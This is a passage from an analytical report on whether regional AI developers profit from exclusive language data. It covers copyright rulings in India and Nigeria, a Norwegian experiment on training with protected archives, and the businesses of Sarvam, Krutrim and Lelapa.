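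Opting out may also be difficult. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain with companies like Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. A small newspaper that depends on Google for its readers may not want to risk blocking the company's software. Opting out also doesn't affect copies that developers have already made.

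#### India

India has no exception specifically for text and data mining, so the courts have to decide whether it is allowed. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI for training ChatGPT on its reports, and on 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop while the case continues. Prasad (2026), in *OpenAI's Act Of Storing ANI's Works Does Not Amount To Copyright Infringement*, reports that the court did not regard storing the articles as infringement. Mishra, in *Delhi HC Refuses To Restrain OpenAI*, adds that this is the court's view only "at this stage", so it could decide differently after a full trial.

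According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the court reasoned that building language models would become uneconomic if developers needed licences from many sources. The court's view differed from that of a government paper, which had proposed that developers pay royalties under a compulsory licence.

ANI has appealed, arguing that Indian law allows "fair dealing" and not "fair use", according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). Fair dealing covers a fixed list of purposes, such as private study and news reporting, whereas American fair use is an open-ended test that a new technology can more easily meet. The government has not settled the matter either. The Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reports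 that its committee on AI and copyright promised a second paper by February 2026 but had still not prepared it in October.

For now, then, an Indian publisher cannot count on copyright to keep its public articles out of a rival's training data.

#### Nigeria

Nigeria's Copyright Act of 2022 has no specific exception for text and data mining. It allows fair dealing for purposes "such as" private use and non-commercial research, and courts must weigh factors including the effect on the work's market. Because "such as" leaves room for other purposes, a commercial developer could argue that training is one of them, but a publisher could reply that the only research the act mentions is non-commercial. Nigerian courts do not appear to have settled the point. Nigeria also has no equivalent of the EU's database right.

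A Hausa newspaper that sued a foreign company for training on its articles would face an uncertain and expensive case. The company may also have trained its model in another country, under that country's law. Keeping its archive offline and licensing it by contract would protect the newspaper better.

### How much Norway's protected archives added

The Norwegian study directly tested how much worse a rival's model would be if the rival respected the law and left protected archives alone. Norwegian rights-holders had asked for compensation if developers trained AI on their works, and the government wanted evidence of what those works contributed.

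De la Rosa and colleagues built two collections. The smaller had 40 billion words of web text, government reports, out-of-copyright books and other material. The larger had 82 billion, including about 26 billion from copyrighted books and newspapers. Much of the remaining difference was extra text in other Scandinavian languages and English, which the team added to keep each language's share the same.

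The team then trained 7-billion-parameter models on each collection for the same number of steps. It trained one pair from scratch and another starting from Mistral 7B, a model trained mainly on English. It also further trained the from-scratch model built on the smaller collection, using separate groups of protected works, and tested all the models on 28 tasks in Norwegian. The table shows average changes relative to the model trained from scratch without protected works.

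| Protected works added | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| All books and newspapers, in training from scratch | +6.7% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers, in further training | +6.5% |
| Newspapers only, in further training | +6.4% |
| Nonfiction books only, in further training | +3.2% |
| Fiction only, in further training | −1.4% |

Newspapers produced nearly all the gain, though they contained half as many words as the books. Some of the gain may come from the extra training itself, since the comparison model did not get it. Fiction lowered the average score but made the model's writing more varied, which few of the tests rewarded.

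The most important result for a regional developer is that the protected archive made very little difference when the team started from Mistral. The version without the archive even ranked higher on world knowledge. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that either Mistral had already been trained on so much text that more of it brought little improvement, or its training data already included similar Norwegian material. They could not tell which, because Mistral has not published its training data. If the second explanation is right, the archive was less exclusive than its owners thought.

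Norwegian has far more public text than most low-resource and minority languages. In a language with only a few million words online, 26 billion words of newspapers and books would probably help a model much more, but few such languages have large archives. The tests also mostly measured general language skills, and might not have measured what a model learned about one fishing town from 30 years of its local newspaper. Still, most regional developers start from someone else's model, as in the second pair. Before paying for an exclusive archive, a developer would do well to train on a sample of it and measure the difference.

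### Which data stays exclusive longest

The table ranks kinds of language data by how long a holder could keep them to itself. The times are rough estimates based on the costs and obstacles above, and they assume a well-funded rival wants the data.

| Rank | Kind of data | How a rival could get an equivalent | Likely period of exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recordings of speakers who have died | only from another archive, if one exists | indefinite |
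| 2 | Records of customers using a specialised product | win similar customers | as long as the customers stay |
| 3 | Unpublished archives of broadcasters and publishers | license them later, or license a similar archive | the length of an exclusive contract |
| 4 | Transcribed conversation in a predominantly oral language | recruit speakers and scarce transcribers | one to three years |
| 5 | Read speech in a language with many readers | pay new speakers | months |
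| 6 | Translated sentences and instruction examples | generate them or hire translators | weeks or months |
| 7 | Text on the public web | download it | none |

Old recordings, such as Te Hiku's interviews with elderly native speakers, are the hardest data for rivals to match because nobody can make them again. Usage data is harder to match than an archive because new conversations keep arriving, while an archive stays the same and its owner can sell it again to a rival. But a developer can suddenly lose the advantage of usage data if a hospital switches to another supplier.

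How long transcribed conversation stays exclusive depends on the available speech recognition models, because better draft transcripts save labour for any rival who can use them. As these models improve, the fourth row is likely to move closer to the fifth. Translated sentences would rank higher in a language like Kanuri, where models can't yet generate them and a rival would need to find translators.

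Publishing any of this data gives rivals access to it, so a developer that relies on grants with open-licence terms will often have no exclusive data of the kinds in rows 4 to 6, however much it has collected.

A high rank doesn't mean the data is worth much commercially. Interviews with the last speakers of a language are irreplaceable, but they won't help a bank's phone system understand its customers. Recorded calls to the bank would help a great deal and are hard for a rival to get. The developer can collect them only after the bank agrees to use its product, and the first version has to be built on data that competitors can also get.

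## Do regional developers earn a return on language data?

India's Sarvam AI has done unusually well at winning customers whose calls and records could give it exclusive data. Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded the company in 2023, and it sells speech recognition, translation, document processing and chatbots in 22 Indian languages. Its results are a good place to look for a return on local data, though customers may also choose Sarvam for its low prices, because it runs in India, or because the government wants a domestic supplier.

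### Sarvam's revenue and valuation

Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, reports that Sarvam's revenue rose from 15 million rupees (roughly $160,000) in the financial year ending March 2025 to 451 million rupees (roughly $4.7 million) in the next. The dollar figures assume about 95 rupees to the dollar.

The thirtyfold growth is uncertain. Whalesbook's *HCLTech Invests ₹1,427 Crore in AI Startup Sarvam AI* describes the 45.1 crore as unaudited, and Inc42's company profile, *Sarvam AI*, gives at least 29.1 crore for the earlier year, which would make the growth about 55%. Inc42's figure may include interest. Sarvam had raised about $40 million before 2026, and a 7% return on that would nearly account for the gap between Inc42's figure and the one implied by thirtyfold growth.

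Investors valued Sarvam at $1.51 billion in 2026, more than 300 times its latest annual revenue. That valuation reflects what they expect the company to earn, so it isn't evidence that Sarvam's data has earned anything yet.

Indian taxpayers have paid part of Sarvam's costs. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a briefing from the Indian government's press office, puts state support in money and computing at 246.72 crore rupees, or about $26 million. That is five and a half times Sarvam's revenue for the year to March 2026. Any calculation of the return on Sarvam's data would have to count this support as a cost, even though Sarvam didn't pay it.

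### What Sarvam's customers are buying

Sarvam's best-known customer is the agency that runs Aadhaar, India's national identity system. The company supplies voice services in ten languages, and the agency also plans fraud alerts and feedback while people enrol. According to India's Press Information Bureau, the software will run on the agency's premises.

The identity agency's contract with Sarvam is weak evidence that Sarvam's data is better than Google's. Language quality matters for this work because many callers speak no English, but general-purpose models already handle several large Indian languages well. The agency also has strong reasons to want a domestic supplier whose software it can run on its own machines.

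It may not bring Sarvam much new data either. If the software runs inside the agency, the recordings probably stay there too. On-premises sales generally have this problem because the customers who will pay most to keep control of their records are also the least likely to let a supplier train on them.

SBI Life, an insurer controlled by the state-owned State Bank of India, is deploying Sarvam's conversational product, Samvaad, which could reach 80 million customers and 350,000 distributors. Even one rupee per customer per year would bring in 8 crore rupees, nearly a fifth of Sarvam's latest annual revenue. The deployment could also produce conversations about insurance claims in a mixture of Hindi and English, a kind of data that rivals lack. Of Sarvam's known contracts, this one has perhaps the best chance of producing a return on data, provided the insurer lets Sarvam keep the recordings.

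PIB repeats a claim that businesses using Sarvam's conversational products earn up to ten times what they spend. That gain presumably comes from needing fewer call-centre staff, so any supplier's product that worked as well would give customers much the same gain.

### 35 million pages and 500,000 hours a month

According to HCLTech's *Sarvam raises $234 million in first close of $300 million Series B*, Sarvam's systems digitise over 35 million pages, from insurance forms to old land records, and transcribe more than half a million hours of audio each month.

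Handwritten land records in Indian scripts are scarce training material, and a developer that could train on corrected copies would have data its rivals could not download. But insurers and government offices own the pages and can give them to another company.

The audio Sarvam transcribes for customers is potentially worth more. In one month, Sarvam transcribes 16 times as much audio as Project Vaani, Google's large Indian collection, has released so far. In less than nine months, it transcribes 4.3 million hours, the amount of speech without transcripts that Meta used to train its multilingual recogniser. Sarvam's own models produce the transcripts, so training on them uncorrected would reinforce the models' mistakes, but Meta's method shows that a developer can train on recordings alone. Sarvam would need its customers' permission to keep the recordings, and it has not published how many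 give permission.

High usage also doesn't necessarily bring in much money. If Sarvam had transcribed at this rate all year and sold nothing else, its revenue would have been 75 rupees (79 US cents) per hour of audio. Either usage has grown enormously since March or Sarvam charges very little. If customers are choosing Sarvam for its low prices, its success is partly due to cheap computing and an efficient tokeniser.

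### ChatGPT's 330 million users

According to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that Dhruvaraj cites, ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India in May 2026, Google's Gemini had 229 million, and Claude had 72.3 million, up from 13.3 million in December. Many of these people may write in English, but it is hard to argue that a lack of exclusive Indian data has kept the large companies out of the market.

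These companies may also be receiving more Indian conversations than Sarvam, which handles about two million a day. Just one conversation a month from each of ChatGPT's monthly users would come to 11 million a day. Sarvam may have an advantage in the kind of conversation it handles, since few people discuss a lapsed insurance policy with ChatGPT as they would with their insurer.

AI apps have many users in India but earn little from each. From April to June, Indians spent 112.8 crore rupees ($11.9 million) in the ChatGPT app. That was two and a half times Sarvam's revenue for the previous financial year, but only 3.4 rupees (about four US cents) per monthly user. Claude took in 62.2 crore rupees, or 8.6 rupees per user. These sums exclude business customers, who may well pay more. Sarvam's decision to focus on companies and governments looks sensible, because a regional developer would gain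 little by competing for consumers who spend so little.

### What investors paid for

Sarvam raised $345 million of the $399 million that Indian-language AI companies had raised by late October 2026, according to figures from the data firm Tracxn that Das (2026) reports in *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*. The other companies raised $54 million in seven rounds, up from $23 million in nine rounds the year before. In August, Dhruvaraj put Sarvam's total at $309 million, so the company may have raised more afterwards.

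Gnani AI's funding doesn't suggest that investors put a high price on language recordings. The company trained its speech recognition on a decade of real Indian call-centre audio, which is close to an ideal exclusive dataset. It raised $4.2 million in July, about an eightieth of the total Sarvam has raised. If investors mainly wanted language data, we would expect them to spread their money among the companies that hold it. Gnani may have needed less money, though, since training a large language model costs far more than running a speech company.

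Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026) links the concentration of funding to concerns over AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without depending on foreign suppliers. Das reports that sovereign models got a boost on 12 June, when the US government issued an export-control order against Anthropic's models. The order can't explain all of Sarvam's success, because the company announced its first $234 million within three days of it, and investors must have been negotiating well before the order was issued.

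The main investors also had their own reasons for investing. HCLTech, an Indian IT services company, put in $150 million for a minority stake. CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026) reports that HCLTech and Sarvam will develop language models for HCLTech's clients around the world. Nvidia, which makes the chips Sarvam uses, put in $75 million. Sarvam has access to about 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and wants 10,000.

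Sarvam's plans for the money support the same conclusion. Business Today's *Sarvam AI becomes unicorn with $234 million funding* (2026) lists computing power and a new model for coding, cybersecurity and agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). More Odia speech would do very little to help a model find flaws in software. The company is also opening an office in San Francisco, and Business Today's *Sarvam’s next big bet* (2026) reports that it has hired the former head of Google Cloud in India as its president and chief business officer.

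### Hosting other developers' models

On 16 November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that lets businesses run large models on chips in India without buying the hardware. Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, reports that one of its eight models was Sarvam's own and six were Chinese. The Chinese models include DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, although a chat service in Odia would cost several times as much on DeepSeek's own service as on Sarvam's model. Some customers evidently want abilities that Sarvam's model lacks, or work mostly in English, for which the two models use the same number of tokens.

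The launch drew an angry reaction in India. Bordoloi defends it as a practical way to pay for research, but accepts the criticism that public money helps subsidise chips that mostly run Chinese models. The income has almost nothing to do with language data, because customers are paying for computing power in India. Anyone with enough chips can download the same open models and compete on price.

### Krutrim's retreat from language models

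Another Indian company, Krutrim, has already made hosting its main business. Bhavish Aggarwal, the founder of the ride-hailing company Ola, announced Krutrim in late 2023 and planned to build everything from chips to chatbots. It reached a valuation of over $1 billion, but few people used its products. Outlook Business' *Ola's Krutrim in Crisis* reports that its assistant, launched in June 2025, had just over 100,000 downloads by mid-December, when ChatGPT had more than 100 million Indian users. Developers downloaded Krutrim's open models about a thousand times a month.

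Krutrim's linguistics team once had about 600 people, according to Sharma (2025) in *Krutrim Faces Third Round of Layoffs and Leadership Departures*. By September 2025 it had shrunk to about 400, after cuts that included transcribers of Bengali, Malayalam and Punjabi. A spokesperson told People Matters, a human-resources publication, that the annotation project was complete. The company still had the data, but the work of hundreds of people on it had not produced a popular product.

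It is unclear how much of this reflects the value of the data. Outlook Business describes constant changes of direction, missing documentation and about a dozen senior departures, and Krutrim had raised only $50 million from outside investors. A better-run company might have done more with the same annotations, so Krutrim's case is evidence that local data isn't enough on its own, but not that it is worthless.

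Renting out computing has brought in more money. Rediff's *How Krutrim Became India's First AI Unicorn* (2026) reports that Krutrim made its first annual profit in the year to March 2026, on revenue of about 300 crore rupees ($32 million). That revenue was three times the previous year's and more than six times Sarvam's. Entrepreneur India's *Krutrim Shifts to AI Cloud, Reports INR 300 Cr Revenue in FY26* reports more than 25 business clients. But Outlook Business had found no significant customers outside the Ola group, so much of the income probably came from Aggarwal's other companies, which would make it poor evidence of demand.

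### Lelapa AI and the African market

South Africa's Lelapa AI, founded in 2022, has a narrower business. Its main product, Vulavula, turns calls in several languages into structured text for contact centres in telecoms and financial services. Its chief executive, Pelonomi Moiloa, explained in an interview for *Lelapa AI eyes faster, ambitious growth* (Mzekandaba, 2026) that an agent may take a call in isiZulu or Xitsonga, but the employer's systems work in English, so managers cannot search or analyse the recording. Lelapa transcribes and translates it.

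A bank that records calls for compliance gets no benefit from a transcript full of mistakes, so better data could directly win customers in this market. If Lelapa can also train its models on its customers' calls, it is more likely to have a data advantage than a company selling a general chatbot.

Moiloa nevertheless wants to expand beyond Africa. She argues that Lelapa's smaller models, which need less data, would suit most of the world. She said its translation work used 60% less data and 60% less computing than adapting a model normally takes. If that holds up elsewhere, Lelapa could sell the method in many countries, whereas its isiZulu recordings would be of little use in a country like Peru. The method would also weaken any advantage based on owning data, because a rival that copied it would need fewer recordings to catch up.

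Moiloa also said Lelapa wants to grow its revenue and sustain itself, but gave no sales figures. She considers the local start-up environment poorly suited to small businesses and finds that potential customers still struggle to see how AI would raise their revenue or cut their costs, problems that more data would not solve.

The sums available to African voice companies are also small. AethexAI, a British company building voice AI for Africa's low-bandwidth phone networks, raised $3 million (Whitehead, 2026, *AethexAI Raises $3 Million to Build Voice AI*). At the NaijaVoices price of about $345 an hour, that would pay for 500 hours of read speech in each of 17 languages and leave almost nothing for engineers. A company of that size has to rely on open datasets or on recordings from its customers.

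### Selling the data itself

Some organisations sell language data instead of building products with it. Karya, a nonprofit in India, pays people to record and label material in Indian languages and supplies the results to technology companies and others. This is closer to contract work than to owning a scarce asset. A client orders a dataset, and the seller charges for the speakers, the checking and overheads. The seller can earn money even if others could make the same recordings, as long as it does the work well and at a reasonable price.

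A seller that pays for recordings before finding buyers takes a much bigger risk. If it spent $172,500 on 500 hours of speech and charged each company $25,000 for a licence, it would need seven buyers to make a profit, and a single open dataset in the same language could put most of them off. Selling exclusively to one buyer would avoid the search for seven, but that buyer would have to cover the whole cost plus some profit, and the seller could never sell the recordings again.

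Lelapa and its partners projected that first-year income from their isiXhosa speech licence would cover only about 16% of the original cost of collecting the data. Te Hiku Media refused to sell its Māori archive, so nobody knows whether a sale would have covered the cost of decades of broadcasting and digitising.

### Which income depends on exclusive data

Regional developers can make money in several ways, and most of them do not require data that rivals lack.

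| Route to income | Example | What the customer mainly pays for | Dependence on exclusive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech for call centres | Lelapa's Vulavula; Sarvam's Samvaad | accurate handling of real phone calls | potentially high, while other models still fail on mixed speech |
| Government services | Aadhaar | local languages and a domestic supplier | low where general-purpose models work well, higher in smaller languages |
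| On-premises software | Aadhaar | control over confidential records | low |
| Hosting open models | Token Factory; Krutrim | computing power inside the country | none |
| Making data to order | Karya | labour, organisation and checking | none |
| Licensing finished data | the isiXhosa speech licence | recordings that are hard to find elsewhere | high |

Call centres look the most promising because better accuracy can be worth money to the customer straight away, and the calls can supply more data. Sarvam's speech recogniser handles mixed-language speech and low-quality telephone audio. But a regional developer still has to compete for customers with companies such as Google that already supply many businesses with other software.

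Selling on-premises software could protect a regional developer from competition for longer than its language data does. A large general-purpose AI company can copy a better speech recogniser, but it may be unwilling to let a government run its strongest model on the government's own servers. The regional developer would lose this advantage if the large company changed that policy or if the customer installed a good open model itself.

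### Evidence that would show a return

A useful test would have a call centre run the same calls through a regional system and a general-purpose one, both hosted in India and offered at the same price. If the call centre kept renewing its contract for the regional system, neither price nor location could explain the choice. The developer would also need to compare its model with a version trained without its exclusive recordings, since the advantage might come more from good engineering than from the recordings.

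The money can then be worked out roughly as follows:

return = (customers kept because of the data × yearly profit from each × years the data stays exclusive) − cost of the data

Suppose 500 hours of call-centre speech cost $172,500, and three customers who would otherwise have left each bring in $20,000 of profit a year. The developer is still $112,500 short after one year and $7,500 ahead after three. Well-funded rivals could probably obtain equivalent conversations within one to three years, so the developer would barely recover its money even if they took the full three. With ten such customers, it would make a profit in the first year. The same dataset can therefore be profitable for a company with many call-centre clients but not for a start-up with few.

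Licensing is simpler to judge. To show a return, a seller would need fees from all its buyers to exceed the full cost of collection, including costs covered by grants. A project that receives $150,000 from a foundation and $30,000 in licence fees hasn't shown that its data is profitable, though it may do a great deal for the language.

Sarvam could answer much of the question by publishing separate revenue figures for speech, documents and hosting, along with its renewal rates and the share of customers who let it train on their records. For the Aadhaar contract, the agency could also invite foreign companies to install their models on its machines at the same price, then test them against Sarvam's on calls in all ten languages. If it still chose Sarvam, that would be far better evidence than the company's valuation.
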